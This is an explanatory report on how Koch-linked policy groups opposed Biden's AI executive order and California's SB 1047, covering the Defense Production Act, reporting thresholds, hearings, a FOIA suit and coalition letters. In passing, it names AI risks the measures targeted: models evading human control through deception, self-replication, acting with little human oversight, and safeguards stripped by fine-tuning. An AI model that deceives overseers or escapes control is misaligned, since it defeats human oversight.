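# Koch-Funded Groups' Opposition to Biden's AI Executive Order and California's SB 1047

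## The groups, their funding and the two measures

In 2023 and 2024, policy groups that the industrialist Charles Koch had founded or funded opposed two early American attempts to put legal duties on developers of the largest AI models. The first was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The second was SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024.

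A state legislature can create new duties for companies by passing a bill such as SB 1047, but an executive order must rely on a power that the Constitution or Congress has already granted the president. Biden based the part of his order that bound private AI companies on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct, finance and gather information from industry for national defense. Much of the opposition to the order was about the use of that law, while the debate over SB 1047 was mostly about the duties themselves.

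### The groups, from nearest to farthest

Charles Koch and his late brother David made their fortune in oil refining, pipelines and petrochemicals. The Koch network is the collection of advocacy groups, foundations and donors organized around Charles Koch. Nearly three years before ChatGPT appeared, Fortune (2020) reported that the network was moving away from the Tea Party politics of the previous decade and focusing more on technology policy.

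The network's money moves through several organizations. Stand Together Chamber of Commerce pays for political advocacy, among other things. Stand Together Trust, a grantmaker, names Charles Koch as its founder. The Charles Koch Foundation, which Koch chairs, gives mostly to universities. A group missing from one organization's tax return may still have received money from another, so a Koch grant is easier to prove than to rule out.

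Americans for Prosperity (AFP) is the network's main political advocacy group. Charles and David Koch founded it, according to Grist and VTDigger's *How a Koch-funded campaign is trying to reverse climate action in Vermont*. Kindora's *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*, a profile on a site that compiles tax filings, lists the chamber's grants to AFP as $60 million in 2023, $130 million in 2024 and $121 million in 2025, though those may be the years of filing rather than payment. DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* reports that AFP spent more than $157 million to sway voters in the 2024 elections.

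AFP Foundation is AFP's legally separate charitable sister organization. The foundation, not AFP, requested federal records on the executive order and sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request agency records and sue if the agency does not respond in time. The Politico article *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (Chatterjee and Bordelon, 2024) mistakenly attributed the requests and the lawsuit to AFP, an easy mistake because the two organizations share a name, a website and a press contact.

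The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, is tied to the Koch network mainly through its staff and founder. LittleSis' *Neil Chilson*, an entry in a database of ties between powerful people and organizations, labels the institute "Koch-backed". It lists earlier posts for Chilson, the institute's head of AI policy, at Stand Together Trust and at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. The institute's founder also helped launch that center, according to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*. The center was set up with Koch money, and Public News Service (2018) reported that the Koch brothers had pledged $25 million the year before. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its tax return for 2024, lists a further $500,000 for the center but nothing for the Abundance Institute. None of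 these records gives a dollar figure for Koch funding of the institute itself.

DeSmog reports that the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University in Virginia, has received millions of dollars from Koch's foundation. In 2024 the Charles Koch Foundation paid $23,675,637 to the George Mason University Foundation, about 37 percent of the total it paid in grants that year, but did not specify how much of that money, if any, was for Mercatus.

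Charles Koch helped found the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, in the 1970s. The Energy and Policy Institute's *Blocking renewable energy is a top state legislative priority* (2024) lists Cato among several organizations that together received "millions more" from Stand Together Trust in 2022, but does not give Cato's share. Its source is the Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group.

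R Street Institute and TechFreedom have the weakest ties to the Koch network. Both are independent, free-market policy groups, and the Koch grants on record are small. Kindora lists $100,000 from Stand Together Chamber of Commerce to R Street in 2024 and $40,000 to TechFreedom in 2023. AFP's grant in 2024 was 1,300 times the size of R Street's. R Street also has very different donors. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* (2023) records a $100,000 grant for general operations in June 2023, so based on funding alone, R Street could be called a "Hewlett group" about as accurately as a "Koch group".

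None of this shows that a donor directed anyone's position on AI. Free-market groups tend to attract Koch money because they already distrust regulation, and most of them would probably have disliked both measures without it. The Charles Koch Foundation labeled its 2024 grants "general operating support", which at face value lets recipients decide how to spend them, and it answered "No" to the tax form's question about whether it had tried to influence legislation. Some groups do receive more than money from their funders. Stand Together Chamber of Commerce's *Form 990* (2023), which covers 2022, describes helping "strategic partners" through "grants, infrastructure services, and management coaching". AFP depends on such support, which is a reason to treat it differently from TechFreedom.

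The groups' disclaimers are narrower than they may look, because they separate an author's views from an employer's but do not mention donors. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Chilson (2024) noted that the views were the author's and did not necessarily reflect those of the Abundance Institute. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a Mercatus policy brief on the DPA, has a similar notice about Mercatus and the university.

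### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War, and three of its titles still operate. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them:

- Title I covers priority orders. The president can require a company to accept a federal contract and to put it ahead of other work.
- Title III covers financial incentives. The president can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand the supply of goods that national defense needs.
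- Title VII covers general provisions: definitions, voluntary agreements with industry, a reserve of executives whom the government can call up, and the power to gather information.

Presidents of both parties have used the act in peacetime. Trump and Biden each invoked it to respond to COVID-19. Biden later used it for clean energy, and Trump used it in his second term for minerals and energy production. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. As of August 2026, they were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend them by five years.

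Section 705, in Title VII of the act, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, and Chilson told Congress that such assessments were its most common use. The act defines "national defense" broadly, to include energy production, homeland security and space as well as military production.

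Biden's order cited the DPA as a whole, without naming a title or section. Chilson inferred that Section 705 was the most relevant provision. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this in September 2024, when it relied on Section 705 in proposing to turn the order's requirements into quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). The administration was therefore not using the act's better-known powers to commandeer AI companies' output (Title I) or pay them to expand (Title III).

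### What Section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from AI companies and owners of large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023).

The companies in question were those developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and many applications, which performs well, or which someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts to make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception. Such a company had to report:

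- its current and planned training, with the physical and digital protections around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior, and what the company had done about them.

Owners of large clusters had less to tell: that the cluster existed, where it was, and how much computing power it had.

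The reporting provisions required companies to give the government information, but did not require a license, limit training or give any official the power to block a release. Other parts of Section 4.2 covered foreign customers of American cloud companies. Those parts rested on a separate statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so they are not part of the dispute over the DPA.

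Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, Biden's order used compute thresholds to determine who had to report. For most models, the requirement applied if training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it applied above 10^23. A computing cluster had to be reported if it sat in a single data center, had internal network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

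The figures for models and clusters fit together. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or 1,000,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 11.6 days.

Real training runs are much slower than the theoretical maximum speed. At 40 percent of that speed, the same run would take about 29 days, so the cluster rule covered machines that could produce a reportable model within weeks. At full speed, the same cluster would pass the biological threshold in just under 17 minutes.

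### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used the same 10^26 figure and added a cost threshold. Until 2027, a "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The two thresholds coincide when computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. Below that price, the cost threshold alone determines coverage. At half that price, for example, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The bill had no lower threshold for biological models.

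SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model by training it on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. From 2027 a state agency would have set the operation counts by regulation, while the dollar amounts would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation.

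Most of the duties concerned "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Casualties or damage on that scale also counted if a model caused them by acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

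Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol with testing procedures, and publish a redacted copy. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and every copy it controlled, but not copies held by others. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. SB 1047 therefore went much further than the executive order, which had required developers only to provide information.

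SB 1047 would also have required each developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Operators of computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill would have prohibited developers from stopping employees from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, or punishing them for doing so. The same protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

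The attorney general was the main enforcer and could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

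### Dates

The two measures overlapped for most of 2024. SB 1047 was introduced in February, according to the Longterm Wiki, when the executive order was about three months old. Newsom vetoed the bill while BIS was still taking comments on its reporting rule. Three of the groups appeared at a single hearing that March (House Oversight Committee, 2024). Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023) and *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) give the dates of the foundation's investigation and lawsuit, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the first and last days of the order.

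| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 14 November 2023 | AFP Foundation announces FOIA requests about the order |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS sends AI developers a mandatory survey; AFP Foundation sues for the records |
| February 2024 | SB 1047 enters the California legislature |
| 21 March 2024 | Witnesses from R Street, Cato and the Abundance Institute testify at a House hearing on the order |
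| 28 and 29 August 2024 | The California Assembly, then the Senate, pass the final SB 1047 |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes its proposed reporting rule |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the executive order |

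## The case against the executive order and the replies to it

Opponents of the executive order set out their legal case before a House oversight subcommittee on 21 March 2024. The Republican majority called Adam Thierer of R Street, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. The Democrats called Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024), all three majority witnesses objected to Biden's use of the DPA to justify Section 4.2.

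### A production law with nothing to produce

Chilson described the DPA as a law aimed at one risk, that American industry might be unable to supply what national defense and disaster recovery need. He saw no such risk in AI, because the United States led the world in supplying it, and he said the White House seemed, if anything, worried about an oversupply. He added that Section 4.2 would not have eased a shortage anyway, since it would only require companies to provide sensitive information about themselves. He also argued that a president cannot use the DPA to skip ahead of Congress, which was then considering 28 bills on AI.

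Thierer argued that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" because the law is meant to encourage production and the order uses it to curtail some kinds of AI development. He cited a letter that made the same complaint, which 20 state attorneys general had sent to the Commerce Department the month before. When Representative Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the order directed companies to produce, Chilson answered that it directed them to produce documents.

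Huddleston was more concerned with the separation of powers. She said Congress had written the DPA to help presidents meet a national security crisis, and Biden was not responding to one. She also argued that the White House could not claim Congress was ignoring AI, because committees in both chambers were holding hearings on it. She warned that agencies rarely give back power once they have it. Her claim that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming" overstated the requirement. Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of red-team tests but did not put the government in charge of the testing.

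### The power to gather information

These arguments would be strong against an order based on Title I or Title III, which are meant to get goods produced. Section 4.2 rested on Section 705, the information power in Title VII, which does not depend on a shortage and is not meant to increase output. The industry studies it allows are one way for the government to find out whether there is a shortage, so requiring proof of a shortage first would make little sense.

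Burchett asked whether anyone had used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Thierer replied, "Not that I am aware of." Chilson had heard of requests under Biden's order but knew of no earlier case. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security already had a standing program under the act, with regulations for collecting data through surveys of the industrial base. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed adding AI reports to those regulations. Chilson's written testimony had acknowledged this use of the act.

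Later in the hearing, Chilson made a narrower claim that is harder to refute. He said the government had used the act to secure enough of a technology for defense, but never to regulate a technology by making it safer or limiting it. This shifts the dispute from whether the president may demand information to the purposes for which he may demand it.

BIS answered in September 2024, when it proposed the reporting rule. It argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need the most capable ones to remain competitive. BIS said the government therefore had to know how many companies were developing such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and how well the companies protected them from hostile actors. The government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop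 weapons. BIS said the government might then act on the information, for example by stimulating the development of particular models or investing in the defense industry.

Most of this fits Section 705 comfortably, but the last part fits less well. BIS wanted test results showing whether a model could help non-state actors acquire biological weapons, or could copy itself, and said it would use them mainly to decide whether the defense industry needed investment. Collecting such results sounds more like safety policy than industrial planning. Still, the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a court could have accepted this part too.

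Turner Lee defended the order on other grounds, calling it preparation rather than overreach and pointing to earlier work, including voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023. She argued that clear baselines would help companies innovate, and that other countries would set rules if the United States did not. She said Biden had invoked the DPA because Congress had not acted. Representative Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed that an idle Congress creates a vacuum and noted that none of the 28 bills had become law.

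Congressional inaction explains why a president would want to act, but it does not give him the power to. Biden's authority to require these reports depended on whether Section 705 covers them. Turner Lee herself urged Congress to legislate. *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, supported the requirements and asked Congress to authorize them explicitly.

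### A narrower objection from Mercatus

Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student and Mercatus fellow, made the case more carefully in January 2025. Unlike Thierer, Mehra started from the information power and granted that Biden had "plausibly derived" the disclosure requirements from it. But the power covers only what is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act. Mehra argued that the order's concerns, such as discrimination, bias and the displacement of workers, had too little to do with national defense.

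Mehra took those concerns from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, which cover all of its subjects. This weakens the argument, because Section 4.2 dealt with models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Mehra also did not address the defense rationale that BIS had published four months earlier.

Mehra also raised the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Under it, courts hesitate to find that Congress gave an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless the law is clear. Mehra thought courts might extend the doctrine to executive orders, and that the cost of compliance might be large enough to trigger it, but had no dollar figures. The doctrine seems a poor fit because the duty left companies free to build and release whatever they liked.

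Mehra's advice to the incoming Trump administration shows how narrow the objection was. An order on AI could lawfully use the DPA, the brief argues, if it had a concrete connection to national defense capabilities, focused on specific threats and served tangible defense needs. The first condition comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear "nexus" between an order by President Clinton and the purposes of the law behind it. Mehra's examples of lawful measures were:

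- funding autonomous weapons or AI tools for battlefield decisions;
- protecting the supply chains for AI hardware, such as semiconductors;
- requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses, such as cyberattacks on defense networks.

The last of these would go further than Section 4.2, which did not tell developers how to train models. Mehra also expected courts to defer to Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. BIS had already given a similar reason for wanting information about companies' cybersecurity. Mehra's argument therefore implies that Biden could have fixed much of the order by stating its purpose differently and asking for somewhat less.

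The brief appeared in the month that Trump revoked the order. Mehra was still predicting how courts might treat Section 4.2 and cited no ruling on it.

### The reporting rule and the practical objections

BIS first collected the information through a mandatory survey of companies that it had identified as developing or planning large models. The rule it proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to report each quarter any model or computing cluster above the thresholds that they were developing or planned to develop within six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer more detailed questions from BIS. A company with no changes since its last report could have sent a notice saying so.

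Public commenters disagreed about the BIS rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked BIS in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* to expand the rule with broader reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, and a registry of chips. AFP Foundation asked BIS to withdraw the rule.

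The foundation complained that the duty would be "ongoing and indefinite". That was true for a company that kept training models above the threshold, but one that dropped below it could have stopped after seven quarterly reports, or 21 months, with nothing new to report. The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, likewise complained that the new powers had "no logical sunset", because AI was not a temporary emergency. But the DPA also covers peacetime. Its stated aim, which Mehra quotes, is to meet defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

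The risk of leaks is a better objection. Mace cited John Villasenor, a Brookings fellow, who had warned that the reports could become a "target list" for foreign spies and hackers. She added that Commerce had failed to protect its own secretary's email from hackers the year before. When asked, Thierer and Chilson said the department could not keep the data from China or another adversary, while Turner Lee said it could. BIS replied that the act's confidentiality provision, Section 705(d), would protect the reports, and it invited suggestions on how to store them. But a confidentiality rule restrains officials and does little to stop a hacker. Section 4.2 did not require companies to hand over model weights, which limits the damage a leak could do, but it did require them to report where the large clusters were and how they protected their models, which would be useful to an attacker.

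Mace also asked what the government might do with companies' test results. Thierer worried that officials could use them to pressure companies over what their models say, and Chilson worried that people would censor themselves when using such tools. Turner Lee thought they were confusing surveillance with accountability. Most of the tests BIS listed had little to do with politics. They covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. But one category, the use of software "to influence real or virtual events", was vague enough to lend the objection some support.

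Chilson also predicted that some companies would keep their models just below the threshold to avoid reporting, or move abroad. He gave no example and could hardly have had one, because no existing model was thought to have reached the threshold when Biden issued the order. The incentive looks weak, because if 10^26 operations cost close to the $100 million that SB 1047 paired with that figure, a quarterly report would have been a small part of the expense. Larger models trained since January 2025 don't show whether he was right, because the reporting requirement had ended by then.

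The last practical objection was that computation is a poor measure of risk. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from a technology-policy think tank, cited a paper by the AI researcher Sara Hooker on the limits of compute thresholds and asked BIS to adjust the requirements for open-source models. Better methods can produce a capable model with less computation, so a fixed threshold may miss a dangerous small model and catch a harmless large one. The order partly addressed this by requiring Commerce to update the thresholds, and BIS said it expected to do so. Developers can also estimate computation before training starts, when they cannot yet be sure what the model will be able to do. A compute threshold therefore seems defensible as a trigger for reporting, since the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake would only have to file some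 reports. Missed models would have been the larger problem, because the government would have learned nothing about them.

### What AFP Foundation did

On 14 November 2023, two weeks after Biden signed the order and before any of the hearing's witnesses testified, AFP Foundation sent one FOIA request to the Commerce Department and another to the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The complaint it later filed in federal court describes both requests (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2024).

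The foundation asked Commerce for records of the legal authority for Section 4.2, and for emails to and from Secretary Gina Raimondo and other officials that mentioned AI together with certain search terms. One term was "4555", the number of Section 705 in the United States Code. Four months before Thierer told Congress that he knew of no such use of the act, the foundation had evidently worked out which provision was likely to matter. The terms "Obama", "Tristan Harris" and "Center for Humane Technology", a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, suggest an interest in who had influenced the order. In its request to NIST, the foundation used the same terms and also asked for records on the founding of the US AI Safety Institute.

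Both agencies acknowledged the requests, then missed their legal deadlines in December. Commerce also declined to search supervisors' email without their names or job titles. The foundation sued on 10 January 2024 (No. 24-0091), according to the court's stamp, although the foundation's announcement, dated 26 January, describes the complaint as filed "today". The foundation asked the court to make the agencies process the requests, hand over the records and pay its legal costs. It did not ask the court to rule on the executive order, so a complete victory would have left Section 4.2 in force.

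The suit's results are unclear. A Department of Justice list of outcomes in FOIA cases, some of them filed in 2024, includes three other suits by the foundation but not this one, possibly because it was still open when the department compiled the list.

The foundation's public statements relied heavily on the idea of emergency. Americans for Prosperity announced the suit with the line that AI "is a reality, not an emergency" and objected that the order seemed to cover developers with no government contract. Section 705 does cover them, because it applies to "any person". In March 2024, at the House's first hearing on the DPA in over a decade, Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer entered a letter from the foundation into the record. In the passage it published from the letter, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) accuses presidents of using emergency powers to impose their policy preferences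 but does not mention AI.

Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) followed with a formal comment on the BIS rule on 7 October 2024. It objected to the duration of the reports and the risk to companies' proprietary information, and suggested that the government collaborate with the private sector instead.

The groups also drew on one another's work. In a 2024 post on the Americans for Prosperity website, James Czerniawski, an AFP Foundation analyst, quotes Thierer, embeds a post by Chilson and refers to "our friends at the Abundance Institute". The post is evidence that allies shared arguments, but it is far from enough to show that anyone coordinated them.

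### The same law, aimed at Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The threat tests whether the 2024 objections were about the law or about Biden.

Compelling a company to act under Title I is much more intrusive than requiring it to report under Title VII. A Title I order makes the company put the government's work first, whereas a company that must file reports still decides what to build and whom to sell it to. It is legally less clear whether a Title I order could also force a company to supply a product on terms it has refused.

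Someone relying on Chilson's first two points could consistently oppose Section 4.2 and accept a Title I order to Anthropic. Supplying the military is what the act is for, and a company's refusal to sell is arguably a supply problem even in a country with plenty of AI. The other arguments are harder to reconcile with such an order. Huddleston's concern about presidents borrowing crisis powers applies at least as strongly to compelled contracts as to compelled reports. If AI was no emergency in 2024, AFP Foundation would have to explain what had changed to support one. Mehra has the clearest record of applying one standard to both parties, having criticized Trump for using the act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and Biden for using it on baby formula.

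As of April 2026, *Defense Production Act*, the page collecting Americans for Prosperity's posts on the subject, listed nothing later than October 2024. This is weak evidence that the group had said nothing since, because advocacy groups also comment in interviews and on social media.

Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed in September, alleges that since June 2026 the executive branch has been deciding which advanced models companies may release, when and to whom. Section 4.2 of Biden's order gave officials no such power. Huddleston warned in 2024 that developers would have to seek the government's permission, and if the allegation is right, they now do. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for the rules under FOIA, which AFP Foundation also used against Biden's order.

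## The case against SB 1047 and the replies to it

These groups made much of their case against SB 1047 in two coalition letters, from June and August 2024. Legislators amended the bill so much between the two letters that several of the June objections did not apply to the version they passed.

### The two letters and their signatories

The R Street Institute posted the first letter, *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, without a date. ALEC Action (2024), a conservative advocacy group that also signed it, dates its submission to 14 June 2024. The signed copy, International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), has ten names, including Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley for the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer for R Street.

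The second letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), is dated 27 August. R Street and TechFreedom signed it with six other groups: the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Chamber of Progress describes itself as a "center-left" industry coalition in its press release of the next day, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), so the coalition behind the letter extended well beyond the Koch network. In the letter, the signatories regretted that CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, had been reduced to a feasibility study, which is a surprising complaint from free-market groups.

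The other groups did less. Neither Cato nor Mercatus signed either letter, but Cato published a commentary and used its title to mock the idea of a state government offering to help with AI risk. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* lists the commentary among other critiques. Dean Ball, whom Lawfare introduced as a Mercatus research fellow in a podcast on the veto, had criticized the bill since April.

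Americans for Prosperity, which has far more money than the others, signed neither letter. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, does not list it or any other Koch-linked group among the bill's registered opponents. AFP Foundation sued for records on the executive order within three months of its signing, but there is no record of either organization taking comparable action on SB 1047.

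### What legislators changed

The June letter addressed the bill as amended on 5 June. The privacy committee proposed major changes less than two weeks later, and Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, made more on 15 August.

| In the bill of 5 June | Changed in | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Limited duty exemption | June | Safety duties for every developer of a covered model |
| Shutdown of copies held by the developer or a cluster operator | June | Shutdown only of copies the developer controls |
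| "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | August | "Reasonable care" |
| Certification under penalty of perjury | August | Signed statement to the attorney general |
| Frontier Model Division | August | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |

The first objection in the June letter was to the limited duty exemption, which let developers avoid most of the bill's duties if they could give reasonable assurance, before training a model, that it would not have dangerous capabilities or come close to having them. The signatories said this required developers to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse the model, but the exemption was optional, and reasonable assurance is less than a guarantee. The California Chamber of Commerce made the better criticism that developers could not know whether a model qualified until they had trained and tested it. The committee agreed that this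 was confusing and removed the exemption. This solved the problem but made the bill stricter, because developers of covered models could no longer opt out of most of its duties.

The Frontier Model Division would have been a state office, funded by fees on developers, that reviewed their certifications and issued guidance. The June signatories predicted that it would investigate companies' finances to make sure they were not secretly training covered models. Wiener removed the division from the bill in August. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division's three most important tasks went to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors.

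### Guarantee or reasonable care

Critics argued that nobody can promise how other people will use a general-purpose tool. In Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), Ball asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had faced jail for failing to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. Ball also thought the bill might cover someone who used GPT-4 to write a phishing email to a wastewater plant. That would have been very unlikely under the June text, which covered cyberattacks only if they caused at least $500 million in damage and would have been significantly harder without the model. GPT-4 was also too small to be a covered model, since the committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the threshold.

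Wiener (2024) addressed the threat of jail in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a 1 July letter to the investment firms Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. He pointed out that perjury requires an intentional lie, so developers could not commit it by making an honest mistake or a wrong prediction. He added that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary liability law, whatever the model's size.

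Wiener also made the bill sound milder than it was. He told the firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But according to Calvin, the August amendments first limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. Even the final bill allowed a suit over an imminent threat before anyone had been hurt.

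The August change to "reasonable care" was the supporters' best answer. Reasonable care is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation, and it is the most common standard in American injury law. The Legislature's final text listed what a court should consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A developer that did well on these points would not have failed in its duty just because someone misused its model.

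The veto letter hardly engages with this change. Its signatories wrote that developers would have to "provide 'reasonable care' that their models won't create harm", which makes reasonable care sound like a guarantee of results. They also quoted eight members of Congress from California, who thought developers could not reasonably be expected to control everything their users do. The bill did not require such control. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to those members from the bill's supporters, explains that developers had to take reasonable care in testing for dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks before release.

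The supporters were right about the main duty, but another provision was stricter. It banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had taken reasonable care and underestimated the risk. It still did not require developers to guarantee safety, because it allowed them to release a model with a reasonable level of risk.

### Regulating models or their misuse

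The veto letter's signatories acknowledged the amendments but said these could not fix the bill's fundamental problem: "it regulates model development instead of misuse." They argued that laws aimed at people who misuse AI could deal with any misuse. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball likewise objected to "all regulation of AI models rather than people's conduct with AI". No amendment could have met this objection without making SB 1047 a different bill.

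Wiener also supported laws against misuse. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, an August letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill, Wiener (2024) listed nine other AI bills, most of them on deepfakes, election deception and the labeling of AI content. Punishing users makes sense for those harms but works less well for the ones in SB 1047, because one more law is unlikely to deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people with a biological weapon, and that person could never compensate the victims. If a model caused the damage while acting with little human oversight, there might be no user to punish.

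The objection is stronger as a point about fairness to developers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another sponsor, told The Markup (*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*) that SB 1047 would hold AI companies to the same standards as makers of almost any other product. But a large language model has countless uses, while most products have only a few foreseeable ones. The bill reduced this problem by listing a handful of extreme harms, though its last category, other harms of "comparable severity", left the list open.

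### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The June letter's signatories conceded that SB 1047 would not ban any existing "open-source" model, as they called these. But they predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of such models near the frontier, which they said would also hurt safety research. Ball expected the need to monitor users and shut off their access to make releasing such models nearly impossible.

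The June amendments excluded copies of a model outside the developer's control from the shutdown requirement. Wiener told the investment firms that he had never meant to include those copies. Under the August amendments, anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have had no duties as its developer.

The original developer's position was harder to fix, because someone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tried to estimate how little fine-tuning this takes. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the company's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many, could start to change a model's behavior. Yet the original developer would have stayed responsible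 until someone fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the amount of training that brought a model under the bill. The committee, which otherwise praised the bill, doubted that a developer could ensure safety across that range of fine-tuning.

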